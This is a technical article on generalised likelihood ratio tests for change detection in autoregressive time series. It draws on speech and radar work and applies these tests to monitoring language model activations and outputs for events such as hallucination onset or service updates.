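# Generalised likelihood ratio tests for detecting abrupt changes in the activations and outputs of AI systems

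## What is an abrupt change in a time series, and where would one appear in an AI system?

The basic problems in change detection, a branch of statistics, are to decide whether the source of a series of measurements has changed and to estimate when. *Detection of Abrupt Changes* (Basseville and Nikiforov, 1993) gives the example of small faults in an aircraft's navigation sensors, which build up into serious errors in the plane's estimated position. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test, one of the field's standard tools, compares how well the data fit a model that stays the same throughout with how well they fit a model that changes once.

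Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems, especially large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An operator would like an alarm that sounds when a response switches from true statements to invented ones, or when a service starts to behave differently from last week. Such an alarm is of little use unless the operator knows how often it will sound when nothing has changed. This false alarm rate depends on how the measurements normally vary, so it helps to begin with a simple series.

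### A series with memory

$$x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Each value is nine tenths of the value before it plus a fresh random number $e_t$, here an independent draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is an autoregressive process of order 1. The general version, AR($p$), makes each value a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values plus noise:

$$x_t = a_1 x_{t-1} + \dots + a_p x_{t-p} + \sigma e_t$$

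The coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_p$ carry the memory and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose the last value of the example series was 2, so the best prediction of the next is 1.8. If the next value is actually 2.5, the difference of 0.7 is the residual, the part of an observation that the model did not predict from the past. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the model's coefficients first and then compute the residuals from the fitted model. If the model is right, the residuals are close to pure noise, and earlier residuals are of little use in predicting later ones.

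The example series is also stationary, meaning that its statistical properties (mean, variance, correlation over time) stay the same throughout the series. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $1/(1-0.9^2)$, or about 5.3. The correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring values and about 0.35 between values ten steps apart. If the coefficient were 1 instead of 0.9, the series would be a random walk, which is not stationary because its variance grows without limit.

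Even though it is stationary, the example series can stay above zero for dozens of steps. A hundred consecutive values give an estimate of its mean only about as precise as five independent values would. Treating the values as independent would therefore produce many false detections, which is the main reason for working with residuals.

### What can change, and what only looks like a change

A change point is the time at which the process generating the data changes. In an autoregressive process, the mean, the coefficients or the noise variance can change. The table gives the long-run effect of each change on the example series and on residuals still computed with the old coefficient of 0.9.

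| Change | Mean of series | Variance of series | Mean of old-model residuals | Variance of old-model residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of the noise rises from 0 to 0.5 | 5 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise doubles | 0 | 21 | 0 | 4 |

The mean shifts abruptly in the residuals, but the series climbs gradually towards its new level of 5, covering about half the distance in seven steps. The change of coefficient is harder to see. The series varies much less after it, while the old-model residuals vary slightly more and still average zero. Basseville and Nikiforov conclude that, in general, residuals from the old model are enough to detect a change in the mean or the noise variance, but detecting a change in the coefficients requires residuals from both the old and new models.

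Basseville and Nikiforov count a change as abrupt if it is instantaneous or very fast compared with the interval between measurements. Whether a change is abrupt therefore depends partly on how often measurements are taken. A software update that reaches all of a company's servers over an hour is abrupt in a daily series but gradual in a series with one value per second. An abrupt change need not be large, and Basseville and Nikiforov stress that in most applications the hard problem is to detect small changes.

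An abrupt change differs from both a single outlier and slow drift. One unusual reading, or one unusually large $e_t$, leaves the mean, the coefficients and the noise variance unchanged, so the series soon returns to its old behaviour. In slow drift the parameters do change, but not at any one time. *Time-Varying Autoregressions in Speech* (Rudoy, Quatieri and Wolfe, 2009) presents a test designed for drift, which lets the coefficients follow smooth curves because the human vocal tract often moves slowly. The test also detected a jump in the frequency of a simulated resonance halfway through the record, even though smooth curves cannot trace a jump exactly. Conversely, a model with one jump will usually fit a drifting series better than a model with none, so an alarm from a test for jumps does not establish that the change was abrupt.

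### From two hypotheses to a ratio

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the mean, coefficients and noise variance together. The no-change hypothesis is that a single $\theta$ generated all the data $x_1, \dots, x_N$. The change hypothesis is that $\theta_0$ generated the data before an unknown time $t_0$ and a different $\theta_1$ generated the data from $t_0$ onwards.

A model's likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the observed data. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other, and taking its logarithm turns a product over observations into a sum. In the simplest case, the residuals have variance 1 and we test whether their mean has moved from 0 to exactly 1. Each residual $r$ then adds $r - \tfrac{1}{2}$ to the log-likelihood ratio. This contribution averages $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ before the change and $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ after it,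 so the running total trends downwards until the change and upwards afterwards. Basseville and Nikiforov build most of their detectors on this reversal.

Nobody monitoring a real system knows in advance that the mean will move by exactly 1. The generalised likelihood ratio deals with this by fitting every unknown to the data, separately under each hypothesis:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\max_{t_0}\ \sup_{\theta_0,\,\theta_1}\ p(x_1,\dots,x_N;\ t_0,\theta_0,\theta_1)}{\sup_{\theta}\ p(x_1,\dots,x_N;\ \theta)}$$

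The numerator of the generalised likelihood ratio is the highest likelihood that a model with one change can reach, over all possible change times and parameter values. The denominator is the highest likelihood that a model with no change can reach. Some fitted parameters, called nuisance parameters, affect the data but are not being tested. The noise level is an example when only the coefficients are of interest.

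This ratio is never below 1, because the change model reduces to the no-change model when its two parameter sets are equal. The extra parameters improve the fit a little even when the data contain no change. The test therefore needs a threshold, and choosing it is the main difficulty.

Suppose the only unknowns are the starting time and size of a shift in the mean of the residuals, and the noise variance is known to be 1. For a shift that began $n$ observations ago, the best-fitting size is the average $\bar r$ of the last $n$ residuals, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $n\bar r^2/2$. The detector takes the largest such score over all starting times. If the threshold is 4.5, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 90, four residuals averaging 1.5 reach it. It takes 36 residuals to reach it if they average 0.5, so small changes take much longer to detect. A single residual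 of 3 also reaches the threshold, so when an outlier arrives, the test cannot distinguish it from the first observation of a new regime. Later data can distinguish the two, because if the next nine residuals average zero, the score for a shift that began at the outlier drops to 0.45.

### Finished records and streams

A false alarm occurs when a test declares a change that did not happen. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. Raising the threshold for declaring a change lowers both the false alarm probability and the power. Designers usually choose a tolerable false alarm probability, then look for the test with the most power at that level.

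Those two probabilities suit a finished record, such as last month's log, where the analyst has all $N$ observations and runs the test once. The analyst can use the data on both sides of a suspected change, which also helps in estimating when it happened. A detector monitoring a stream has to decide after every observation whether to sound the alarm, using only the data so far. After a real change, the important measure is the detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm it causes. A false alarm probability per test is no longer enough, because the test runs again at every step. Under the no-change model, a residual beyond 3 in either direction occurs about once in 370 observations, so the detector just described would sound at least that often on a stream with nothing wrong. Engineers therefore describe how often false alarms occur on a stream by the average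 run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm.

How much delay to accept in return for fewer false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Basseville and Nikiforov contrast a false tsunami warning, which has severe and costly consequences, with a false boundary in a speech recording, which the next stage of a recognition program can often correct. They also say that operators will quickly stop using a factory monitor that gives frequent false alarms.

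### From control charts to speech

Change detection was first used for quality control in factories. In 1931 Walter Shewhart introduced control charts, which compare the average of each batch of measurements with fixed limits. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM, a running sum of the log-likelihood ratio that restarts at zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The basic CUSUM requires a guess at what the data will look like after the change. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that it is asymptotically optimal when the guess is right, and derived the generalised version for cases where no guess is available. Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, applied the GLR to linear dynamic systems whose internal state jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time, with failing components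 and manoeuvring vehicles in mind. By 1984, when Willsky surveyed the field in *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, applications included electrocardiograms and motorway traffic. Basseville and Nikiforov's 1993 book brought the factory and control-engineering traditions into one framework. In 2009 Rudoy and colleagues derived a GLR test for autoregressive models of speech with a constant false alarm rate, meaning that in long samples the chance of a false alarm does not depend on the unknown parameters of the unchanging series.

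### Three kinds of series from an AI system

A digital speech recording is an evenly spaced series of numbers, thousands per second. With a language model, the analyst first has to choose what to measure and what counts as one time step, and there are at least three reasonable options.

The time step can be a token within one response. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) computes 33 features for each token, including the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words. The change point is the start of a hallucination, which is defined as a passage that human annotators marked as made up. A typical response in Itkin's data has about 120 tokens. A hallucinated token has a 91% chance of being followed by another, so hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens. Itkin regards that as long enough to treat each passage as a stationary regime of its own.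 But these passages are much shorter than a sensor failure, which lasts until someone replaces the sensor, and a detector that needs 36 observations to build up evidence would miss most of them.

A second choice is a series with one value per request in live traffic. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes recording each completed interaction (the prompt, the response and any feedback that followed) and reducing it to a score for some property of interest, such as how often people correct the answers or how well the answers agree with the retrieved documents. A busy service yields a very long series. Its weakness is that the score can change for many reasons, among which Xie lists model updates, new groups of users, changes in the documents the system retrieves, and adversarial use. A wave of unfamiliar questions after a news event could trigger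 the same alarm as a faulty update.

Repeating a fixed set of test prompts, say every hour, prevents changes in what users ask from affecting the series. A lasting change in the answers then points to the model or the software around it. Customers can run this check without inside access to the system. The series is still noisy, because most services pick each token partly at random. It also grows slowly, since hourly tests give 168 values a week, and each one costs money.

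### From thousands of numbers to one

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A large model produces thousands of them per token at each layer. An autoregressive model of order 1 for vectors of 4,096 activations has nearly 17 million coefficients, but a response of 120 tokens supplies fewer than half a million numbers from which to estimate them. That is too little data to fit the model separately before and after every candidate change time, so the analyst has to reduce the vector to fewer dimensions first.

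One way to turn activations into a one-dimensional series is to project them onto a fixed direction $w$. At each token $t$, the analyst records $x_t = w \cdot h_t$, a weighted sum of the activations $h_t$. The direction might be the difference between the average activations on truthful statements and on invented ones. The analyst can at least fit an AR($p$) model to this series.

The other common reduction is a prediction error, an approach taken from older engineering work. Willsky describes a filter, designed on the assumption that nothing has changed, that predicts the next observation from past ones. The residual is the observation minus the prediction, and it should be small if nothing has changed. For activations, the analyst would train a predictor on ordinary responses and record the size of its error at each token. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which direction a change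 will take, but the size of the error alone doesn't show that direction.

Both reductions discard information that no later test can recover. For example, a change in the activations perpendicular to $w$ leaves $x_t$ unchanged. Basseville and Nikiforov make the general point that if a statistic responds to changes only through its mean, it cannot detect a change that leaves the mean the same. Internal representations are also specific to each model and often inaccessible once a system is deployed, so Xie would base monitoring on the observable record of prompts and responses and treat the representations as an optional refinement.

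## How is the likelihood ratio computed for an autoregressive process?

After an analyst reduces an AI system's activations to one time series, the generalised likelihood ratio compares the likelihood of that series under two autoregressive models, one with fixed coefficients and one whose coefficients change over time. Rudoy and colleagues set up the second model so that ordinary least squares gives both likelihoods, and the ratio reduces to a comparison of the two models' residual variances.

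### Coefficients that vary with time

Under the change hypothesis, each coefficient is a function of time:

$$x_t = a_1(t)\,x_{t-1} + \dots + a_p(t)\,x_{t-p} + \sigma e_t$$

A model free to choose new coefficients at every step could fit any data perfectly, so the functions need a restriction. Rudoy and colleagues write each one as a constant plus a weighted sum of $q$ other functions of time:

$$a_i(t) = \alpha_{i0} + \alpha_{i1} f_1(t) + \dots + \alpha_{iq} f_q(t)$$

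The analyst picks $f_1, \dots, f_q$ in advance and estimates only the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. Rudoy and colleagues used Legendre polynomials. If $u$ runs from $-1$ at the start of the record to $1$ at the end, then $f_1 = u$ and $f_2 = (3u^2-1)/2$. Each coefficient therefore varies linearly with time when $q=1$ and quadratically when $q=2$. Sines and cosines, or wavelets, would also work.

This model has $p(q+1)$ weights. The no-change hypothesis is that the $pq$ weights on the time-varying functions are all zero, which reduces the model to an ordinary AR($p$) model. For $p=2$ and $q=4$, the model with change has ten weights and the model without change has two.

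The noise level $\sigma$ is constant under both hypotheses, and neither model includes a mean. The analyst therefore subtracts the average of the series first and tests only for changes in the coefficients. Detecting a shift in the mean of a series with autoregressive noise requires a different likelihood ratio, such as the one in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026).

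### From the likelihood to two variances

The first $p$ values have no complete past from which to predict them. Rudoy and colleagues take them as given and work with the likelihood of the other $N-p$ values, an approximation that stops mattering as the record grows. Given its past, each $x_t$ has a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction, with variance $\sigma^2$. Writing $r_t$ for the residual, the log-likelihood is

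$$\ln L = -\frac{N-p}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=p+1}^{N} r_t^2$$

The coefficients appear only in the sum of squared residuals. Whatever the value of $\sigma$, the likelihood is highest when that sum is smallest, so the best coefficients are the least-squares ones. This remains true when the coefficients vary, because the model is still linear in the weights. With $p=1$ and $q=1$, for example, it is

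$$x_t = \alpha_0\, x_{t-1} + \alpha_1\, u_t\, x_{t-1} + \sigma e_t$$

which is a regression of $x_t$ on two known columns of numbers, $x_{t-1}$ and $u_t x_{t-1}$.

Next comes the noise variance. Setting the derivative of $\ln L$ with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\hat\sigma^2 = \sum r_t^2/(N-p)$, the average squared residual. With this value in place, the last term of the log-likelihood equals $-(N-p)/2$ for any data, and the maximum is

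$$\max \ln L = -\frac{N-p}{2}\left[\ln(2\pi\hat\sigma^2) + 1\right]$$

The expression holds for both models, with $\hat\sigma_0^2$ for fixed coefficients and $\hat\sigma_1^2$ for varying ones. In the difference between the two maxima, everything cancels except the variances. By convention, statisticians double the difference:

$$T = 2\ln\Lambda = (N-p)\,\ln\frac{\hat\sigma_0^2}{\hat\sigma_1^2}$$

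The fitted coefficients have dropped out because they affect the likelihood only through the quality of the predictions, which $\hat\sigma^2$ already measures.

With a record of 200 values and models of order 2, each model makes 198 predictions. If the residual variance is 1.00 with fixed coefficients and 0.93 with varying ones, then $T = 198 \times \ln(1.00/0.93) \approx 14.4$, and the data are about 1,300 times as likely under the model with varying coefficients. The ratio is this large because the effect of the 7% reduction in residual variance accumulates over 198 predictions. In a record of 50 values, the same reduction would give $T \approx 3.5$.

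Whether 14.4 is enough for an alarm depends on the number of extra weights, since each one improves the fit slightly even when there is no change to detect. Rudoy and colleagues take the threshold from a chi-squared distribution that depends only on $p$ and $q$. The units of the series don't matter, since multiplying every value by ten increases both variances a hundredfold and leaves $T$ the same.

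The fitting method also affects the test when records are short. Speech engineers often taper the ends of the record towards zero and then use the autocorrelation method, which has fast algorithms but treats the signal as zero outside the record. Rudoy and colleagues compared the methods on simulated records of 196 samples, with 5,000 trials. Tapering made changes harder to detect, and plain least squares gave the more precise test.

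### Brandt's test

An older approach, which A. V. Brandt published in 1983, assumes that the coefficients jump once. The analyst picks a candidate time $r$ and fits three ordinary AR($p$) models, one to the whole record, one to the first $r$ values and one to the rest. Tyagi, Bourlard and Wellekens (2006), in *On Variable-Scale Piecewise Stationary Spectral Analysis of Speech Signals for ASR*, write the resulting likelihood ratio in terms of three residual variances. Doubled to match $T$, its logarithm is

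$$B_r = N\ln\hat\sigma^2 - r\ln\hat\sigma_a^2 - (N-r)\ln\hat\sigma_b^2$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ belongs to the whole record, $\hat\sigma_a^2$ to the part before $r$ and $\hat\sigma_b^2$ to the part after it. If the whole record of 200 values has a residual variance of 1.00 and its two halves have 0.90 and 0.96, then $B_{100} \approx 14.6$. Since $r$ is unknown, Brandt's statistic is the largest $B_r$ over all candidate times.

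This form of the test also responds when only the noise changes, because each part has its own noise variance. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through the 200 values. The variances are then 1 and 4 in the two halves and 2.5 overall, so $B_{100}$ is about 45. Such a change does not systematically increase $T$, because varying the coefficients would not improve the predictions. Brandt's version, or a separate test on the variance, is therefore better suited to an analyst who expects an AI system's outputs to become more erratic without a change in how each value depends on the last.

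Searching over $r$ requires many more fits than computing $T$, which needs only two. Rudoy and colleagues let $r$ run from $2p$ to $N-2p-1$, which for 200 values and order 2 means 192 candidate times and 384 segment fits. The usual chi-squared theory also does not apply to the statistic when it is maximised over $r$, as Quandt found from sampling experiments in *Tests of the hypothesis that a linear regression system obeys two separate regimes* (1960).

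Brandt reduced the computation by comparing a growing window of past data with a short sliding window of recent data, and searching for the exact time of the change only after an alarm. Basseville and Nikiforov describe a trial on recorded speech that tested this shortcut against the divergence algorithm, which also compares a long-term model with a short-term one. Brandt's statistic fluctuated much more from sample to sample, which made its threshold hard to set. Tyagi and colleagues, who divided speech into steady segments for a recognition program, chose the threshold that gave the best recognition on a development set. That works with labelled data and a measure of success, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate for the threshold.

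*Multiple Change Point Detection and Validation in Autoregressive Time Series Data* (2019) uses a likelihood ratio related to Brandt's. Another method proposes the change times, and the ratio is then used to check whether the segments on either side come from the same autoregressive process. If the same data are used for the proposals and the check, the search over times still biases the ratios upward.

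### How the tests compared in simulation

Rudoy and colleagues simulated a single resonance of the kind that the vocal tract produces. They passed white noise through a filter that amplifies frequencies near a chosen centre, which makes the signal an AR(2) process:

$$x_t = 2\rho\cos(\omega)\,x_{t-1} - \rho^2 x_{t-2} + \sigma e_t$$

Here $\omega$ is the centre frequency in radians per sample and $\rho$, a number below 1, sets the width of the resonance. Halfway through each record they raised $\omega$ and kept $\rho$ fixed, so only the first coefficient jumped. At 16,000 samples per second, the jumps in frequency were 100, 300, 500 and 700 Hz. The records had 80, 240, 400 or 560 samples (5 to 35 milliseconds of sound). They ran 1,000 trials for every combination, with $p=2$ and four Legendre polynomials, and also simulated records with no jump to measure false alarms.

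Jumps were easier to detect when they were larger and when the record was longer, as one would expect. It is less obvious why smooth curves can detect a jump at all. To see why, suppose the coefficient of the example series from the previous section falls from 0.9 to 0.5 halfway through 200 values, with a noise variance of 1. The table compares three ways of modelling the coefficient, leaving out the small improvements that come from fitting noise.

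| Model of the coefficient | Fitted value | Residual variance | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.82 | 1.085 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1.00 falling to 0.48 | 1.029 | 10.5 |
| One jump at the correct time | 0.9, then 0.5 | 1.000 | 16.2 |

The straight line has the wrong shape, but it is high where the true coefficient is high and low where the coefficient is low, which is enough to remove about two thirds of the avoidable error.

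More polynomials would follow the jump more closely, but each one adds $p$ weights that also fit noise. In simulations with 100 samples and a 700 Hz jump, Rudoy and colleagues found that raising $p$ or $q$ beyond what was needed to model the signal lowered the chance of detection at every false alarm rate. For speech, they chose $p$ by a rule of thumb of two coefficients per kilohertz of bandwidth. That rule comes from the acoustics of the vocal tract, so it gives no basis for choosing $p$ for a series of activations. A low order may often be enough. Basseville and Nikiforov report that the divergence algorithm divided speech at nearly the same places with order 2 as with order 16. As for $q$, *Auto-Regressive Approximations to Non-stationary Time Series, with Inference and Applications* (2021) describes a related test of constant coefficients in which the number of functions grows with the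 length of the record.

The polynomials must also suit where the change falls and how long it lasts. For a small jump halfway through a record, a straight line captures 75% of the squared variation in the coefficient. If the jump comes nine tenths of the way through, the line captures only 27%, but four Legendre polynomials still capture 82%. These slowly varying functions suit changes that last for a good part of the record, and they fit brief disturbances less well. If the coefficients shifted for 11 tokens in the middle of a 120-token response (both typical lengths in Itkin's data) and then returned to normal, four polynomials would capture only about a quarter of the variation.

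Rudoy and colleagues compared their test with Brandt's, using two polynomials and records of 100 samples with a 500 Hz jump halfway through. Brandt's test detected fewer of the jumps at a given false alarm rate, even though its assumption of a single jump was exactly right. It did better only when they supplied the time of the jump, so that it no longer had to search. Searching reduces detection because it requires a higher threshold. In records without a jump, the largest of the 92 scores is usually well above the score at any one time.

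A comparison at one record length and one jump size is weak evidence for a general ranking. As records get longer, the evidence from a real jump grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the penalty for searching grows much more slowly. Brandt's test also captures the whole jump, while two polynomials capture only part of it, so it should eventually outperform the smooth-coefficient test. The smooth-coefficient test's advantage is probably confined to short records, which are what an analyst of single responses would have.

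Rudoy and colleagues also computed $T$ for about 75,000 vowel and diphthong recordings from a standard speech collection. Average $T$ ranged from 32 to 95 for simple vowels and from 131 to 302 for diphthongs, such as the sound in "boy". Higher values are expected for diphthongs because the vocal tract moves during the sound. But diphthongs also tend to last longer than simple vowels, and $T$ grows with the length of the record, so some of the gap may reflect duration.

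### When the change is gradual

In a second comparison, the centre frequency moved gradually over 300 samples, in straight-line segments. The smooth-coefficient test again detected more of the changes. Although these gradual changes had no single change time, Brandt's test also reported one for each record, often close to the start or the end.

Two effects combine to produce these spurious times. Brandt's statistic rises when a coefficient drifts in a straight line, because a jump halfway through the record captures 75% of the variation. A jump only 30% of the way through still captures 63%, so the score is nearly flat across the middle of the record and no candidate time there stands out.

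The scores are erratic near the ends. In a segment of five values, an AR(2) model predicts only three of them and has two coefficients to fit them with. By ordinary regression theory, the fitted residual variance will fall below 1% of the true noise variance about one time in seven. If the segment has its own fitted variance, such a chance fit adds about 14 to the score, as much as the real improvement in the worked example of 200 values. When the score is flat in the middle, one chance fit near an end can easily produce the maximum.

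The usual remedy is to exclude candidate times near the ends, in regions that Basseville and Nikiforov call dead zones. Tyagi and colleagues required at least 160 samples before a candidate time and 100 after it. This excludes little in speech, where 260 samples last about 33 milliseconds. Under the same rule, a response of 120 tokens would have no candidate times.

Allowing several change points does not solve the problem, because the fitting procedure can then represent a slow drift as a series of jumps. *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (Ng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1998 analysis of earthquake records by Adak, in which a model made of stationary segments needed an excessive number of changes. A model that allowed gradual variation within each segment fitted much better. The 2026 method also allows such variation. Within a segment,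 the autoregressive coefficients and the noise level follow polynomials in time, as the coefficients do in the 2009 test. Between segments, the curves may jump, or they may stay continuous but change slope abruptly (a "kink"). Separating gradual from abrupt change would be useful for a service whose mix of users shifts over a month and whose operator also installs an update one day that month. Brandt's test would treat both as one jump, and $T$ alone does not date either.

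### From one series to many

The derivation carries over to a vector of $d$ measurements. Each coefficient $a_i$ becomes a $d \times d$ matrix, because every measurement may depend on the past of every other, and the noise variance becomes a $d \times d$ covariance matrix $R$. In the likelihoods that Basseville and Nikiforov give for this case, the determinant of $R$ takes the place of the variance, and the same steps as before lead to

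$$T = (N-p)\,\ln\frac{\det\hat R_0}{\det\hat R_1}$$

The determinant measures the volume over which the residuals scatter, so it falls if the predictions improve in any direction.

Some changes appear only in how measurements depend on past values. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two variables. Before the change, each variable is a fixed multiple of its own last value plus noise. After it, each depends on the other's last value instead, with opposite signs. If the multiple is 0.9 and the noise variance is 1, both variables have a variance of 5.3 before and after the change, and they remain uncorrelated throughout. A monitor that tracks only means, variances and correlations at each moment would therefore miss the change.

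An autoregressive model of the first variable alone would detect the change. That variable starts as an AR(1) process with coefficient 0.9 and becomes an AR(2) process with coefficients 0 and $-0.81$. Modelling a single variable can therefore require more lags than modelling the vector it comes from. In general, a one-dimensional projection of a first-order vector process is not exactly AR($p$) for any finite $p$, so the order the analyst chooses for projected activations is an approximation.

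The number of coefficients makes it hard to use whole activation vectors. A first-order model of 4,096 activations has nearly 17 million coefficients, and the noise covariance adds 8.4 million unknowns. Brandt's test would need a full set of these estimates for each side of every candidate time. The smooth-coefficient test with $q=4$ would need five coefficient matrices, or 84 million coefficients.

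The likelihood ratio is undefined when a segment has too little data. Each activation has its own 4,096 coefficients, so a segment with 4,096 predictions or fewer can generally be fitted perfectly, with residuals of zero. The determinant of the residual covariance is zero unless the segment has at least 8,192 predictions. Splitting a 120-token response in half gives 59 predictions on each side, so the ratio is defined for at most 29 measurements, and a reliable fit requires far fewer. Three measurements would be reasonable, with nine coefficients to estimate from 177 numbers on each side.

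Khamesi and colleagues reduce the problem only after estimating the full matrix. Their detector updates this estimate after every observation, then monitors its few largest eigenvalues, which describe how quickly the main patterns in the data decay and whether they oscillate. In the two-variable example, the eigenvalues move from 0.9 and 0.9 to $0.9i$ and $-0.9i$. Each update takes on the order of $d^2 r$ operations for $r$ eigenvalues, or roughly 170 million for 4,096 activations and ten eigenvalues, which modern hardware can manage. But the detector still has to estimate the full matrix, which a few hundred tokens cannot determine. Other methods that Khamesi and colleagues review assume that most entries of the matrix are zero, or that a few patterns account for all of it. If true, these assumptions reduce the data needed, but nobody can check them on one short response.

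When testing a single response, the analyst should use other data, such as a collection of ordinary responses, to choose which few dimensions to keep. Picking the direction that moved most in the tested response would mean searching over thousands of dimensions, much as Brandt's method searches over times, and would find an apparent change in almost any response.

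## Why is the false alarm rate constant, and over what?

Rudoy and colleagues set the threshold for $T$ without knowing the coefficients or the noise level of the series. Radar engineers had already faced a simpler version of this problem. A radar sends out a pulse and measures the power that returns from each short interval of distance, called a cell. An aircraft raises the power in one cell, but so can receiver noise or echoes from waves and rain. The operator needs to know how often noise will trigger an alarm without knowing in advance how strong it will be.

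### A threshold that follows the noise

In the radars of the 1960s, the noise power in a cell roughly followed an exponential distribution, so the chance that it exceeded $c$ times its mean was $e^{-c}$. A threshold at 13.8 times the mean gives one false alarm per million cells. If a rougher sea doubles the mean, the same threshold is only 6.9 times the new mean, and the rate rises to one per thousand cells.

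H. M. Finn and R. S. Johnson, writing in RCA Review (1968), proposed adjusting the threshold using noise levels sampled at nearby locations. In the common version, called cell averaging, the radar averages the power in $M$ neighbouring cells and sounds an alarm if the tested cell exceeds $a$ times that average. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the factor for a chosen false alarm probability $P$:

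$$a = M\left(P^{-1/M} - 1\right)$$

The false alarm rate does not depend on the noise level. Suppose the mean noise power is $\mu$. For a given average $\bar x$ of the $M$ neighbouring cells, the tested cell exceeds $a\bar x$ with probability $e^{-a\bar x/\mu}$. Averaging this over the possible values of $\bar x$ gives a false alarm rate of $(1+a/M)^{-M}$. The mean $\mu$ cancels because it scales the tested cell and its neighbours equally.

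Having to estimate the noise level makes the radar less sensitive. For a false alarm probability of one in a million, $a$ must be 15.7 with the 56 neighbouring cells used in the 2025 paper, and 37 with only eight. If the noise level were known, 13.8 would be enough.

This false alarm rate is constant over all noise levels, as long as the neighbouring cells have the same noise level as the tested cell. Near a coastline, the levels may differ. If half of the neighbouring cells cover calm water and return almost no power, the false alarm probability rises to the square root of its intended value, for example from one in a million to one in a thousand.

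### When the constancy is exact

Cell averaging works because its decision depends only on a ratio. More generally, suppose the data are $\sigma z$, where the noise level $\sigma$ is unknown and the distribution of $z$ is known. If a statistic takes the same value on $\sigma z$ as on $z$, its distribution cannot depend on $\sigma$. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms at one noise level then gives 5% at every level, for any amount of data. *CFARnet* (2022), which trains neural networks to have a constant false alarm rate, notes that many classical detectors have this property exactly or in the limit of long records.

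Two radar tests show that whether the false alarm rate is exactly constant depends on what varies. Both look for a signal of known shape in noise, and estimate the noise's unknown correlations from separate training data. E. J. Kelly's 1986 test assumes that the noise is equally strong in the training data and the tested data. *The CFAR Adaptive Subspace Detector is a Scale-Invariant GLRT* (Kraut and Scharf, 1999) derives the likelihood ratio without that assumption. Its statistic depends on the angle between the measurement and the expected signal, after adjusting for the noise correlations. Doubling the measurement but not the training data raises Kelly's statistic and leaves this angle unchanged. Kelly's test therefore has the same false alarm rate at any noise level the two data sets share. Kraut and Scharf's test also keeps its rate constant when the noise levels differ between the data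 sets.

The autoregressive statistic $T$ is also unaffected by scale, so for a stationary series with normal noise its false alarm rate is exactly constant over $\sigma$, even in a short record. The rate's dependence on the coefficients is harder to eliminate, because changing a coefficient from 0.9 to 0.5 alters the correlation between successive values as well as their variance, and rescaling can't restore the correlation.

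Tang, He and Kay (2016), in *Adaptive Signal Detection and Parameter Estimation in Unknown Colored Gaussian Noise*, met the same difficulty in detecting a signal in autoregressive noise. When the coefficients and noise variance are known, their likelihood ratio statistic has an exact chi-squared distribution. When the variance is unknown, they obtain an exact $F$ distribution, which allows for the error in estimating it. For a signal with two unknown weights, the 5% threshold on the $F$ statistic is 3.55 with 20 observations and approaches 3.00 as the number of observations grows. When the coefficients are also unknown, they use a related test whose statistic follows a chi-squared distribution only in long records.

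Dufour and Kiviet (1996) derived exact tests for structural change in first-order autoregressive models with normal noise. The test of Rudoy and colleagues works for autoregressive models of any order but relies on a large-sample approximation.

### Why the coefficients drop out in long records

The smallest version of the test has one lag and lets the coefficient follow a straight line, $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 u_t$, where $u_t$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ over the record. If nothing changes, the true slope $\alpha_1$ is zero, and in a long record its estimate $\hat\alpha_1$ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $3(1-a^2)/N$, where $a$ is the constant coefficient and $N$ is the number of values. With 200 values, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.05 when $a=0.9$ and 0.12 when $a=0$. A fixed threshold on $\hat\alpha_1$ would therefore have a false alarm rate that depends on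 $a$.

The likelihood ratio divides the squared slope by its variance:

$$T \approx \frac{\hat\alpha_1^2}{3(1-a^2)/N}$$

This is approximately the square of a standard normal variable, whatever the value of $a$. A series with a high coefficient has a larger variance relative to its noise, so it gives a more precise estimate of the slope. The ratio compensates by giving more weight to a departure of the same size.

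With $pq$ time-varying weights, $T$ is approximately the sum of $pq$ such squares. The distribution of this sum is called chi-squared with $pq$ degrees of freedom. It has mean $pq$ and variance $2pq$. As the record grows,

$$\Pr(T > \gamma) \to \Pr(\chi^2_{pq} > \gamma)$$

Rudoy and colleagues obtain this from a general theorem about likelihood ratios that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. The left side concerns a series with unknown coefficients and noise variance, but the right side involves only $p$, $q$ and the threshold. The false alarm rate is therefore constant, in long records, over all noise variances and over the coefficients of AR($p$) processes that meet these conditions:

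- The process is stable, so that the effect of each random number $e_t$ dies away. For a random walk, with a coefficient of 1, the estimates are not approximately normal even in long records. Coefficients just below 1 require very long records.
- The order $p$ is high enough. Otherwise the residuals still contain predictable structure.
- The analyst chooses the record, $p$ and $q$ without looking for a change first, and runs the test once.
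- The record is long compared with the number of fitted weights, $p(q+1)$.
- The random numbers $e_t$ are independent, with the same finite variance throughout. They need not be normal, because each estimated weight averages many of them.

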